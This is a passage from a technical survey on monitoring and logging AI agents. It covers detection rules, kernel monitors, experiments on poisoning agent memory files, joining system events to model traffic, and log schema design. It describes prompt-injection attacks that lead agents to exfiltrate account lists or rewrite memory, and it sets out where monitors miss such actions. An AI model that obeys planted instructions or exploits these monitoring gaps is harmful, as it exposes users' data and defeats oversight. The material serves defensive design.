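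Security companies have begun to write operating-system rules for particular agents. Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* is a detection rule for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on its user's computer and can execute shell commands. The rule matches when both of these hold:

- The parent process is Node.js, the JavaScript runtime on which OpenClaw runs, and its command line contains "openclaw" or one of the product's two earlier names.
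- The new process is on a list of shells, script interpreters and system utilities, including bash, PowerShell, Python and the download tool curl.

Elastic's rule leaves out five exact commands that list neighbouring devices on the network. Elastic wrote it after malicious add-ons for OpenClaw ran disguised commands that downloaded more programs and targeted cryptocurrency wallets and passwords.

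Coding agents also start shells routinely during legitimate work. Elastic acknowledges that build scripts and other legitimate automation will trigger the rule, and gives it medium severity. It tells analysts to look for encoded commands, downloads and access to credentials, and then to review the user's conversation with the AI for signs of injected instructions. The operating-system event doesn't include that conversation, so the analyst has to fetch it by hand from the agent program. The rule is much more useful to a company that has banned OpenClaw, because any alert shows that the program is running and the purpose of the shell command matters less.

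A kernel product may also cover much less than its position allows. Toyoda and colleagues tested ActPlane, which enforces policies through eBPF, on the same 15 actions. They counted an action as checked if it reached a monitor, whether or not the monitor judged it correctly. A kernel monitor could in principle cover 13 of the actions. ActPlane checked seven, including an attempt to start a program, which it stopped. It checked none of the seven tool calls because it had no hooks on the channels that carried them. The gateway arrangement checked those seven, so the two together covered 14 of the 15 actions, though the results come from separate runs.

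Designers may find the method more useful than the counts. Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the policy forbids, and continue only if the monitor refuses it and a record of the refusal appears. They then compare the monitor's log with an independent kernel sensor. A team that does the same with its own agent will learn more than it would from a vendor's description of coverage.

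### The self-state experiment

Recording more system events does not necessarily make harmful ones easier to recognise. Chen and colleagues tested this with attacks on self-state. Their agent, openclaw-core, is a lightweight program that reproduces OpenClaw's main loop, its tool handling and how it loads memory, instructions and configuration from files. It ran on Linux under an ordinary account, while the monitoring software ran under another account that the agent could not access. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already hijacked the agent and examined what the operating system could still do.

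The agent's four workloads were coding exercises, research questions, operations tasks that included changing its own settings, and general help with files. The researchers collected 176 normal runs to train detectors and kept another 60, from 20 scenarios repeated three times each, to count false alarms. The agent changed its self-state in 32 of those 60 runs.

In 35 of the 55 attack runs, a poisoned message, file or tool result led the model to write the attacker's content into a self-state file. In the other 20, the researchers used the agent's account to make a harmful change directly, for example to a file's permissions.

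Five sources recorded each run: two Linux file-notification services (inotify and fanotify), the Linux audit service, eBPF probes and a Sysdig capture of system calls. The researchers needed several because no single source identified the process, the file and the operation in every case. They merged four of the sources and kept inotify as an independent check. They also tested four operations on each of four kinds of self-state file and found a record of all 16 changes. No source reported dropped events in the normal runs.

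The detectors use different parts of this material. AIDE compares files before and after a run. Falco applies rules to system events, and in this case the rules were written for self-state files. STIDE is based on the system-call method of Forrest and colleagues and flags any sequence of six calls that is missing from normal runs. UNICORN looks for unusual structure in a graph of processes and files. The other five use only the size and timing of writes and some context, such as the kind of file.

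| Detector | Attacks caught | Normal runs flagged | Flagged among normal runs that changed self-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| Falco | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 | 21 of 32 |
| STIDE | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 | 32 of 32 |
| UNICORN | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 | 27 of 27 |
| Size and timing, one baseline | 19 of 23 | 10 of 60 | 10 of 32 |
| Size and timing, baseline per workload | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
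| Logistic regression | 15 of 23 | 7 of 60 | 7 of 32 |
| CART (decision tree) | 15 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |
| FIGS (sum of small trees) | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 32 |

UNICORN's totals are smaller because it could not process some of the graphs. The five write-specific detectors apply to only 23 of the 55 attacks because the rest had no write with a usable size.

AIDE's results look impressive except in the last column, which shows that it flagged every normal run in which the agent changed its self-state. It flagged no other normal runs, so its alarm only indicates that a file has changed. That could be valuable for a file that should never change. But when an agent updates a memory file as part of its work, the alarm doesn't show whether the update was legitimate. STIDE caught every attack by flagging nearly everything, including 26 of the 28 normal runs that left self-state alone.

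The write-specific detectors did find a real difference between attacks and normal writes. The two size-and-timing baselines score each write as

score = max(|δ − μ|/σ, |q − μₜ|/σₜ),

where δ is the change in the file's size and q is the logarithm of the time since the last write of the same kind. The averages μ and μₜ and the standard deviations σ and σₜ come from normal runs. A score of 2 or more raises an alarm. If writes to a memory file usually add 120 bytes, with a standard deviation of 40, a harmless note of 230 bytes scores 2.75 on size and raises a false alarm. The wording of the note never enters the calculation.

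CART flagged 65% of the attacks it could assess and only 9% of the normal runs that changed self-state. If the attacks it could not assess are counted as missed, it caught 15 of 55, or 27%. If one run in a thousand were an attack, as in the earlier hypothetical deployment, and the other rates stayed the same, AIDE would raise about 560 false alarms for every real one, and CART about 180. That is too many for either to be the only trigger for human review.

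The researchers also traced which process wrote to which file in 21 attacks and 21 clean runs of the same tasks. They identified the writer and the target in all 42 runs. They then looked for a chain from a file the agent had read to the write that followed. They could do this in 13 runs of each kind, and they found the chain in 12 of the 13 attacks and all 13 clean runs. In the other eight attacks, the instruction arrived in a message or over the network, so there was no file read to find. This tracing did not show which changes were harmful, but it is very useful after an incident, when someone already knows that a change was harmful and wants to know how it happened.

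Attempts to prevent attacks had the same problem. Three Linux controls (a setting that makes a file immutable, and the access-control systems AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six methods the researchers tried for altering the main memory file. All three also blocked an update that the operator had approved, because the update used the same account and operation as the attack. Simpler file permissions blocked only some of the six methods.

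Chen and colleagues conclude that the system recorded the writes well enough, but the detectors lacked the context to judge them. Useful context might include the file's role, the agent's current task, and whether the agent had reached a stage at which it was supposed to update its memory. They suggest sending updates through a trusted program or a separate approval step, so that changing self-state requires its own decision rather than just a file write. They did not test such a design or say which context would be enough.

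The results support this conclusion for detectors that, like the ones tested, do not receive the text of the files. AIDE came closest because it compares hashes, but a hash shows only that a file has changed, not how. The experiment did not test how well a monitor would do if it read the old and new versions of a memory file. The text alone might be enough to reveal some attacks, such as a new instruction to send copies of all documents to an outside address. It would not reveal others, such as a false account number in a note, which looks much like a correct one.

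The numbers also come from one reference agent on Linux and from small samples. The 60 normal runs represent 20 independent scenarios, so the 95% interval for AIDE's false-positive rate is 33% to 73%, and CART's detection rate on the attacks it covers could be anywhere from 42% to 90%. The four workloads were chosen to differ from one another and don't represent the mix of tasks in any real deployment. For example, an agent that rarely updates its memory would cause AIDE far fewer false alarms. The overlap between approved and malicious updates will probably carry over to other agents and operating systems better than any of the rates.

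### Joining system events to model traffic

*HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine language models could find attacks in system logs from ordinary computers, with no AI agents involved. Average precision was 0.893 on one family of datasets but fell to 0.614 on a noisier one, while the average false-positive rate rose from 0.008% to 0.128%. The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the researchers cut each log to a window around a known attack. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still have to guess whenever an approved and a malicious action left the same record.

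A different approach is to add the missing context from another source. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join system events to the agent's conversation with its model. Their eBPF probes attach to functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where the messages between agent and model are readable before encryption or after decryption. Other probes record processes, files and connections. AgentSight then links the two streams in three ways:

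1. It follows process ancestry, so that a command started by a shell that the agent started still counts as the agent's.
2. It looks for system events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a response from the model.
3. It matches file names, web addresses and commands in the model's response against the arguments of later system calls.

A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the events fit the task.

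In the main security test, a user asked a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation sent the agent to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent then read the computer's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server, using a command disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified sending the file as unrelated to the build. A system log without the conversation would have shown a file read and a connection, which also happen in ordinary builds.

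The test shows that the connection can be made, but Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, with no detection or false-alarm rates. It is therefore unclear how often the method works or how many ordinary builds the second model would have called attacks. They measured an average slowdown of 2.9% over three coding tasks with three runs each. Joining by time is fragile when several agents work at once, so matching ancestry and arguments becomes more important. Because AgentSight copies decrypted conversations, it loses much of the privacy that operating-system records otherwise keep.

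A designer can also check the records from one recording point against those from another, without a language model. If the kernel records a change to a memory file but the agent program's log has no tool call that explains it, then either the log is incomplete or something else changed the file, and both possibilities deserve attention. This check does not help when a hijacked agent makes an ordinary, fully logged tool call, because the two records then agree.

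### Whether written reasoning can supply the context

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text sometimes contains the information a monitor needs. For example, an agent about to update its memory might write that the user asked for the change, or that it is following instructions on a web page. A monitor inside the agent program can record this text if the framework exposes it, and AgentSight can capture any of it included in the model's messages. A gateway receives it only if the agent program forwards it, and ordinary system events don't include it.

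An agent's written reasoning comes from the same model that the attacker may have hijacked. If a planted instruction presents the theft of a file as a build step, the model may treat it as one and describe it that way in its reasoning. Errico therefore places the model's output on the untrusted side of the specification, together with documents, web pages and the agent's memory.

Written reasoning may also become less useful to monitors as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make it less informative: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what the written steps contain. Better pretraining and some changes to model architecture strengthened the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could strengthen the second. OpenAI calls both abilities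 imperfect measures of monitor performance, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

Written reasoning is still worth recording, but a monitor should give more weight to incriminating reasoning than to innocent reasoning. If an agent writes that it will save an instruction from a web page into its permanent memory, the monitor has good reason to hold the update for review. If the agent writes that the user requested the update, the monitor should look for the request in the user's own messages and treat the update as unapproved if it isn't there.

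## Choosing the event types and fields of the log

After deciding where to record actions, a designer has to decide what each record will contain. Most log formats combine fixed fields with an open part. The fixed fields, such as the time, the agent and the event type, mean the same thing in every record, so a designer can write rules based on them. The open part holds data specific to each call, such as its arguments. The designer chooses which details get a fixed field, which of those fields are mandatory, and how much of the original call to keep.

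### Three formats in current use

Microsoft Sentinel's schema for AI agents, Agent Event, is much looser than the rules for Sentinel's other logs. Microsoft's *The Advanced Security Information Model (ASIM) common schema fields reference (preview)* requires every record to have an event type from a fixed list and a result of Success, Partial, Failure or NA (not applicable). In version 0.1.0 of Agent Event, the event type is optional free text. Microsoft says it set no list because the area is still evolving and agents can do so many different things.

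Agent Event has only seven mandatory fields: the number of events, the start and end times, the product, the vendor, and the schema's name and version. A record can therefore be valid without naming the agent, the tool or the action. Optional fields hold the tool's name and the original request and result as text. Microsoft's table for these events has five columns for the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, but none for the standard result or for the document, account or file the agent acted on.

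OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span, a timed record of one operation, for each tool call. It recommends recording the tool's name but makes the arguments and result opt-in, so a default installation doesn't record them. OpenTelemetry gives similar advice for prompts and model outputs, citing storage costs, regulation and the need to restrict who can read them. The conventions list eight kinds of operation. Half are ways of calling a model, and nearly every tool call is labelled "execute_tool". A separate field for the type of tool mainly records where the tool runs, so it doesn't distinguish reading a document from publishing it.

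These conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Wang's list of current operations includes planning and memory, which the earlier text lacked. A memory operation would be a useful label for changes to an agent's self-state if the framework reports them as memory operations and not as ordinary file writes.

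The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a vendor-neutral format for security logs of all kinds. It combines attributes from a shared dictionary into event classes. One class, API Activity, covers create, read, update and delete operations, according to lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, a copy generated from version 1.9.0-dev. An optional set of AI attributes can extend this class. According to the security-data company Tenzir, the set adds one object describing the model and another describing the context of the message. The second object records whether the participant is a user, an assistant, a tool or an agent, but that role doesn't show what the action did.

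*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the security non-profit OWASP, shows how to fit agent activity into OCSF. Its three sample records cover a database query, a completed tool execution and one agent delegating a task to another. All three have activity number 1, which means "Create" in OCSF's API Activity class, although the query only reads customer data. The arguments appear in a section named "unmapped", and the first two samples put the same query in different places within it. The query text has a question mark in place of the customer's number, so an analyst who finds it still can't tell whose data the agent read.

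| | Sentinel Agent Event 0.1.0 | OpenTelemetry tool span | OCSF as OWASP maps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event type | Optional free text | "execute_tool" | Number from a fixed list, 1 in all three samples |
| Tool name | Optional | Recommended | Under "unmapped", and sometimes also in the operation field |
| Arguments | Optional text | Off by default | Under "unmapped" |
| Result | Optional text | Off by default | Response code and message in one sample |
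| Success or failure | Optional error details | Error type if the call failed | Status in one sample |
| Agent | Recommended | In linked spans | Recorded as the actor |
| Person behind the task | Optional | No field | Absent from the samples |

The OpenTelemetry column describes only the tool span. A span belongs to a trace, a set of linked spans that usually includes one for the agent's run, so an analyst can often find the agent there. If a filter discards the parent span, the tool call stays in the log without a record of which agent made it.

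### A document made public

Suppose an agent calls a tool named set_access on document 8841 and changes the audience from "restricted" to "anyone with the link". The arguments contain the document's number and the new audience, and the tool returns "ok". The next table shows what an analyst could learn about this call from each format. It assumes the Sentinel connector fills in the optional tool and request fields, and the OCSF record follows OWASP's second sample, which includes a status.

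| Question | Sentinel | OpenTelemetry, default | OpenTelemetry, arguments and result on | OCSF as OWASP maps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool ran? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which document? | In the request text | No | In the arguments | Under "unmapped" |
| Who can read it now? | In the request text | No | In the arguments | Under "unmapped" |
| Who could read it before? | No | No | No | No |
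| Did the call fail? | If the connector reports errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the analyst knows that set_access ran for a fraction of a second and reported no error. A call that made the document private again would leave the same kind of record. This overlapping pair is awkward because someone may have made the second call to repair the damage done by the first.

The Sentinel record contains the answer, but as text in the vendor's own wording. One service may write "anyone", another "anonymous" and a third "public", so a rule meant to cover all of them has to search for every variant. If the connector fills in only the mandatory fields, the analyst learns only that some agent product logged one event at a certain time.

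In the OCSF record, activity number 1 makes the change look like a creation. A more accurate mapping would use "Update", but that label would also apply to correcting a typo in the title. The arguments under "unmapped" show a reader which kind of change was made, and a rule can use them too if it is written for this particular layout.

None of the formats records the previous audience, because neither the call nor the reply contained it. The analyst therefore can't tell whether the agent exposed a private document or repeated a setting already in force. Someone has to look up the earlier setting in the document service's history, or the monitor has to read it before the call and add it to the record.

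### A fixed list of types or free text

A fixed list of event types lets one rule cover every connector. If the type is free text instead, three connectors might label the change to document 8841 "tool_call", "PermissionUpdated" and "file.share", all valid in Agent Event. A rule then has to include every label, and it stops working without an error message if a vendor changes one.

Microsoft also has a good reason for leaving the field open. A fixed list may have no suitable entry for a tool released after the list was written, and connector authors who have to choose an entry anyway will choose badly, as in OWASP's sample records. A wrong value from a fixed list can do more harm than an unfamiliar phrase, because an analyst searching for reads has no reason to look at events labeled as creations.

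OpenTelemetry takes a middle course by requiring an instrumentation to use a listed value if one applies and letting it make up its own otherwise. This works well for kinds of operation that the list doesn't cover, but it does little for tool calls, because "execute_tool" already applies to them and nobody has a reason to add a more precise value.

Sentinel's other schemas handle this better by keeping two fields, one for a type from the list and one for the source's original label. The label takes up a few dozen bytes and lets a designer check how the connector assigned the type, or reassign it later. An agent log should have both fields, even if its list starts with only four or five types.

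A designer can also make the types more precise without a very long list by using separate short lists for the verb and the kind of object. Five verbs and eight kinds of object give 40 combinations, with only 13 values to define and maintain. "Update, permission" is then a different type from "update, document text". But "update, permission" still covers both opening and closing access, so a policy on public documents also needs the log to record the audience.

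*OpenAgentFlow* uses a similar division, with separate fields for the channel, the action type and the target. Its action types describe the mechanics of an action (a tap, text input, a tool call, an API invocation). An agent working on screen might make document 8841 public with three taps, on "Share", "Anyone with the link" and "Done". Only the last tap changes anything, but all three have the same type. The system's checkpoint therefore infers further attributes from the event, including the type of effect and whether the step commits the change. Mechanical types are easy to assign correctly, but someone still has to write the code that interprets them, and a mistake in that code has the same consequences as a wrong label.

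### How many fields to make mandatory

Security engineers faced this choice when they tried to make intrusion detectors from different vendors report alerts in one format. Debar, Curry and Feinstein (2007) described that format, the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF), in the internet specification RFC 4765. An IDMEF alert had to identify the detector, give a creation time and include a classification. The source, target and impact assessment were optional because detectors differed greatly in what they could observe. A section named AdditionalData held anything that had no field of its own.

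Light requirements made valid alerts easy to produce but did not make them comparable. The classification was a name in free text, so two detectors could report the same attack under different names. If both also cited an entry in a public list, such as the CVE number for a known vulnerability, a correlation program could match their alerts. Ordinary agent actions have no CVE numbers. If two connectors use different names for making a document public, a program can match their records only by a shared event type or by fields for the document and its audience.

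Mandatory fields give connector authors an incentive to enter placeholders. Microsoft warns that a source that can't supply a mandatory field won't support most of the ready-made content built on the schema. The schema should at least distinguish "none" from "unknown". "Approval: none" means that the monitor checked for an approval and found none, while "approval: unknown" means that it could not check. A rule that treats the two alike will either block legitimate actions or let unapproved ones through.

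Ferrando's design standardises the envelope around each event but not every payload inside it. The envelope has five parts: an identifier, the source, the kind of event, the time, and a data section that can hold any set of named values. A new source is easy to connect because its details go into the data section unchanged, but each monitor must then be configured to find the fields it needs. In the incident-response example, the configuration for the monitor that checks the order of steps includes 17 field paths and excludes four fields of raw content, and 57 lines of code turn the selected values into true-or-false statements. Payloads still have to be reconciled, but only in the fields that some rule uses.

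The phase and a shared call identifier belong in every event's envelope, though many logs omit them. The phase records whether the event is an attempt or a completed action. If a monitor blocks a call to set_access, the attempt belongs in the log, but a record containing only "update, permission, document 8841" would make it look as if the document became public. When a call goes through, the system may log both the request and the completion, so counting events without checking the phase would give twice the number of changes. An analyst can use the shared call identifier to join the two events.

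The other field is a sequence number. In Ferrando's system, each event gets the next number on arrival. If a delivery to a monitor is missing, the system marks that monitor as out of step, so it doesn't silently continue with an incomplete history. Times alone can't reveal a missing event, because a lost record looks the same as a period with no events.

An *OpenAgentFlow* event has nine fields: session, agent, channel, action type, target, payload, provenance, auxiliary context and time. The separate target field is valuable because the Microsoft and OpenTelemetry formats have no equivalent for a document. However, the prototype's example targets include both an application (Calendar) and an operation (contacts.lookup), so the name is ambiguous, and document 8841 might appear only in the payload. The schema's documentation should specify whether the target is the service, the operation or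 the object that changes. Preferably, the schema would have a field for each.

The evaluation of *OpenAgentFlow* gives some idea of how much the extra context helps, although it didn't test the fields one at a time. The complete system made the right decision in 94.0% of 300 constructed cases. AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor that received the earlier actions in order but no structured record of where values had come from, reached 93.0%. The safety classifier Llama Guard reached 87.3% when it received only the current action. Adding text from earlier in the session before that action lowered its accuracy to 73.3% and the share of attacks it blocked from 77.9% to 53.5%.

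The last comparison is the most informative because only the input changed. More context made that classifier worse, probably because it could not separate the pending action from the history. Keeping each detail in its own field avoids this problem, since each detector can take only the fields it was built for. AgentSpec and the complete system differ by one percentage point, or three cases out of 300, which is too few to show that the additional structure helped.

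A larger test used 1,220 recorded decisions from AgentDojo. A language model that judged every action directly was right in 91.5% of cases, caught 98.6% of the unsafe actions and wrongly stopped 11.4% of the safe ones. The complete system used the same model for only 502 of the actions and handled the others with rules and checks that need less computation. It was right in 97.6% of cases and wrongly stopped 2.0% of the safe actions, but it caught slightly fewer of the unsafe ones, 96.6%. Structured events made this division of work possible, but the order of the checks and the policy also contributed to the improvement.

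### Normalising on arrival or later

A monitor that blocks actions has to normalise at least some fields on arrival, because it must decide before the tool runs. A monitor that only searches past events can keep the original records and convert them whenever someone runs a query. Sentinel supports both approaches, with a table for agent events already in the common format and parsers, which are small functions that convert a product's own records when a query runs.

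Converting on arrival makes queries simple and fast, and it lets the designer remove passwords or personal data before anything is stored. But mistakes become permanent if the originals are gone. Suppose a mapping labels set_access as "read" for three months. If the log contains the original tool name and arguments, the designer can correct the mapping and apply it to the old records. If it contains only "read", no query will find the documents that became public in those months.

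Ferrando tested a case in which the converted field was wrong. An agent tried to send a report containing a secret key, but the field describing the report marked it as containing no secret. The monitor that relied on this field approved the report. A second monitor read the text itself and blocked it. Across seven constructed workflows, each monitor alone let through two of the six unsafe requests, for different reasons. Together, they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe requests. The numbers are too small to estimate error rates, but the failure is realistic because any mistake by the program that computes a derived field carries over into that field.

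Keeping originals takes space and creates the second copy of sensitive material discussed earlier. The second copy is usually the harder problem, and the space is often manageable. A company whose agents make a million calls a day, averaging four kilobytes of arguments and results per call, would store four gigabytes a day, or 360 gigabytes over three months.

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems store prompts and outputs separately and put only a reference in the span, which allows different access rules for the two. This also works for tool arguments. Ordinary analysts can search the normalised records, and an investigator with permission can follow the reference to the original. The conventions don't yet define a common field for such references, so each organisation has to choose its own. It must also make sure that the content doesn't expire before the records that point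 to it.

A designer who can't keep all arguments can keep selected ones. For document services, the object and the new audience fit in a few dozen bytes and reveal little about the text. Someone has to choose the fields for each tool in advance, and selective logging fails for general-purpose tools such as a shell, where the whole command may matter.

### Shortening the log

Organisations also reduce their logs by dropping or merging events. Performance-monitoring systems, including many that use OpenTelemetry, often keep only a sample of all traces. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but it can easily miss rare harms. If a system keeps 10% of traces at random, a single harmful action has a 90% chance of leaving no record. If a harm takes three steps, each in a separately sampled trace, the log has a one in a thousand chance of containing all three. OpenTelemetry recommends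 running the hook that stores content externally even for traces the sampler drops. A security log similarly needs to exempt tool calls from sampling.

Too many small events also make a log hard to use. Earlier versions of the OpenTelemetry conventions produced a separate event for every message in a conversation. According to the database company Greptime (2026), long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to query and connect, and later versions put the chat history on the span or in a single event. Merging loses nothing if the merged record keeps all the messages in order.

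Repeated reads and writes of the same files take up much of the space in operating-system audit logs, so researchers trying to shorten the logs often merge the repeats. If an agent reads a spreadsheet 40 times, and neither the agent nor the file receives anything new in between, one record with a count and the first and last times is enough to show where the data could have gone. That record is not enough to check a limit on reads per minute, because 40 reads spread over an hour can produce the same record as one read at the start of the hour and 39 in its last minute.

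Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, looked for a general way to measure what a shortened log still proves. Earlier work had mostly shown that a method kept enough evidence for a few chosen attacks. They defined measures for different assumptions about what an investigator will need:

- The strictest treats every discarded event as lost evidence.
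- A less strict measure considers whether the log still shows which programs and files could have influenced one another.
- Their new measure, attack preservation, considers whether the log keeps the events that reveal an attack, and permits heavy reduction of typical activity.

They also built a reduction method, LogApprox, based on the last of these. It condenses the routine file activity of ordinary processes and leaves unusual events unchanged. In their tests, it kept all the events that identified the attacks and shortened the logs about as much as earlier methods did.

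Attack preservation in agent logs depends on attacks looking unusual, but in the self-state experiment, approved and malicious memory writes left nearly the same records. A method that condenses typical behaviour could therefore discard the write that an investigator needs. It would be safer to preserve the links between reads, writes and messages, and to exempt changes to permissions, memory and configuration from any reduction.

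The designer can also run the earlier pair comparison on shortened logs. Suppose that an agent reads a spreadsheet, reads a planted instruction, reads the spreadsheet again and then publishes it. If the log merged the two spreadsheet reads into one early record, it would look as if the agent had finished reading the spreadsheet before the instruction arrived.

### New tools and leftover types

Any fixed list needs a place for actions that don't fit, and OCSF commonly provides two values for them. In the list of AI roles that Tenzir reproduces, 0 means the role is unknown and 99 means it is not on the list. The same distinction is useful for event types. If an action is logged as "unknown", the source didn't supply enough detail, and the usual remedy is a better connector. "Other" means that the source described the action well but no type covers it, so the list needs to be longer.

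Agent logs would benefit from a separate event type, "unclassified", for tools that nobody has reviewed yet. Otherwise, a newly connected payment tool ends up in "other" beside hundreds of harmless calls that someone has already reviewed. The separate type also lets the designer set a stricter policy for new tools, such as requiring approval for each call until someone assigns a type. Frequent approval requests will annoy users if new tools arrive every day. A workable compromise is to let unclassified tools read but not change anything. The account's permissions must enforce this limit, because the monitor can't yet tell which calls are reads.

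The right time to classify a tool is when an administrator connects it, before an agent has called it. An agent framework usually has a definition for every available tool, with its name, description and arguments. OpenTelemetry can record these definitions but advises against doing so by default because they can be large. Recording them only when they change avoids most of the extra data. It also shows when a tool has kept its name but gained a new argument, which a record of names alone would not show. If set_access gains an option that applies a change to every document in a folder, the type assigned to the old version may no longer fit.

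Adding a new channel for actions takes more work than adding a tool. In *OpenAgentFlow*, a new channel needs a hook that intercepts the action and a component that converts it into an event. Existing policies still apply unless the channel introduces a new kind of action. The system uses the event only to decide whether to allow the call. If it allows the call, the original goes to the tool in its own format, so a conversion error can cause a wrong decision but can't corrupt the action.

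### Changing the schema

Schemas for agents will change often, and a change can disable a rule without anyone noticing. In version 1.37 of its conventions, OpenTelemetry replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. A query that selects events by the old name finds nothing in records that use only the new one, which is the same result it would give if there were no such events.

OpenTelemetry tries to prevent such surprises. Existing instrumentations should keep producing their old version by default, and users can switch to the latest one with a setting. The disadvantage is that a large organisation will have several versions at once, perhaps for years. Sentinel makes the schema version a mandatory field in every record, so a query can handle each version separately. OWASP's OCSF samples also include a version, 1.0.0, which is much older than 1.9.0-dev.

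Defaults can change as well as names. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentations to capture prompts and completions as long as users could turn this off. The later conventions recommend leaving them out unless users turn capture on. An organisation that upgrades its software could lose part of its evidence even if every field keeps its name, so it should check after each upgrade that the fields still contain values.

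The rules that assign event types need their own version number, separate from the schema's. If a designer moves set_access from "update" to "share", the log changes a great deal while the schema stays the same. If each record includes the version of the rules, an analyst who notices a sudden rise in sharing can tell whether the agents' behaviour or the labelling changed.

Adding an optional field is usually safe, but splitting a type is riskier. Suppose the designer divides "share" into "share internally" and "share externally". Old records can't be divided unless they contain the recipient, so anyone comparing records from before and after the change has to merge the new types again. A detector that learned normal sequences from the old labels will probably flag every session that contains the new ones, because neither was in its training data. The designer should relabel the training data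 from the original records, or run the old and new types side by side until enough new data has accumulated. Giving an existing label a new meaning is worst, because old and new records then look comparable when they are not.

Microsoft released version 0.1 of Sentinel's network schema as a preview before it had a common model, then replaced it with version 0.2 to match that model. The Agent Event schema is also at version 0.1, so organisations that build rules on it should expect changes, possibly including the addition of a list of event types, which it now lacks.

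A scheduled test action can catch many of these failures. Once a day, a test agent makes a dummy document public, and the team checks that the expected event appears, that its important fields have values and that the rule raises an alarm. If a field's name, a default setting or a mapping has changed, the next day's test will raise no alarm. The test covers only the connector and tool it uses, so each important source needs its own test.

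## Classifying tool calls by what they do

A log with a good list of event types can still mislead if the monitor assigns them badly. A monitor can label each tool once, when an administrator connects it, and apply that label to every call. It can also read the arguments of each call, or compare the state of the system before and after the call. For the set_access call on document 8841, the tool's label is "update, permission", the arguments show the new audience, and only a comparison with the previous setting shows whether anything changed.

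| | By tool | By arguments | By observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | The tool's name, description and parameters | The same, plus the values in the call | The state before and after the call |
| When the label is ready | Before any call | Just before the call runs | After the call, or after a trial run on a copy |
| Main cost | A review of each tool and each new version | A parser or model working on every call | Snapshots, and access to the system that changed |
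| What it misses | Differences between two calls to the same tool | Effects that the text of the call doesn't reveal | Reads, and changes on systems out of the monitor's reach |

A label based on an action's effects usually comes too late to prevent harm. A monitor can avoid this by first running a command on a copy of the project folder, but many outside services offer no copy for testing a payment or an email. A monitor that has to decide before the action therefore relies mostly on the tool and its arguments.

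### Five labels for each tool

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, an access-control system that gives every tool five labels.

| Label | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | Whether the tool acts on the computer, an online service or a device such as a door lock |
| Action | Read, write, execute | The kind of operation |
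| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | How much damage the operation could do |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether the result may contain personal information |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether the result may contain malicious text |

The action label borrows its terms from Linux file permissions. Deleting a file counts as WRITE because it modifies stored content, so it has the same label as correcting a typo. Sending a message and making a bank transfer both count as EXECUTE because they trigger behaviour that others can observe. A rule based on the action label alone can't distinguish a deletion from an edit, or a payment from a chat message.

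The sensitivity label recovers some of this detail. HIGH is for operations that may cause irreversible harm or financial loss, or endanger someone. The labelling instructions give a transfer as an example of HIGH and sending email as an example of MODERATE, so the label distinguishes the two. A tool that permanently deletes files can also be HIGH, while one that changes a display setting is lower. The privacy label separates a tool that returns health records from one that returns the weather, although both are READ.

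None of the five labels can distinguish between two calls to the same tool. A file-reading tool may return a lunch menu on one call and a list of salaries on the next, and both calls get the same privacy label. Ji and colleagues accepted this limit deliberately because an attacker may control the arguments. They based their policies on the operation and its result, although their rule language can also match arguments against a pattern.

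After an agent receives unfiltered content from an external tool, their main rule denies any write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity for the rest of the task. Together with a rule against emailing sensitive personal data, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, where 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. But the main rule would also stop an agent from paying a genuine invoice that arrived through an unfiltered email tool.

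The researchers measured false alarms on another benchmark, API-Bank, and found only two. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. They suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also let through instructions planted there.

### Hints from the tool's developer

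With MCP, the developer of a tool can supply some labels along with it. The protocol's 2025 specifications define four optional hints:

- **Read-only:** the tool doesn't modify its environment. The default is false.
- **Destructive:** the tool may delete or overwrite things, and not only add them. The default is true.
- **Idempotent:** repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false.
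- **Open-world:** the tool deals with outside entities, as a web search does. The default is true.

A client that follows the defaults will treat a tool without hints as one that can destroy data and reach the outside world. The destructive and idempotent hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only.

A tool's developer sets its hints, so a malicious developer can mark a deletion tool as read-only, and an honest one can forget to change a hint after adding a new option. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Even when accurate, none of the four hints identifies payments or private data, and "open-world" covers both searching the web and publishing a post on it.

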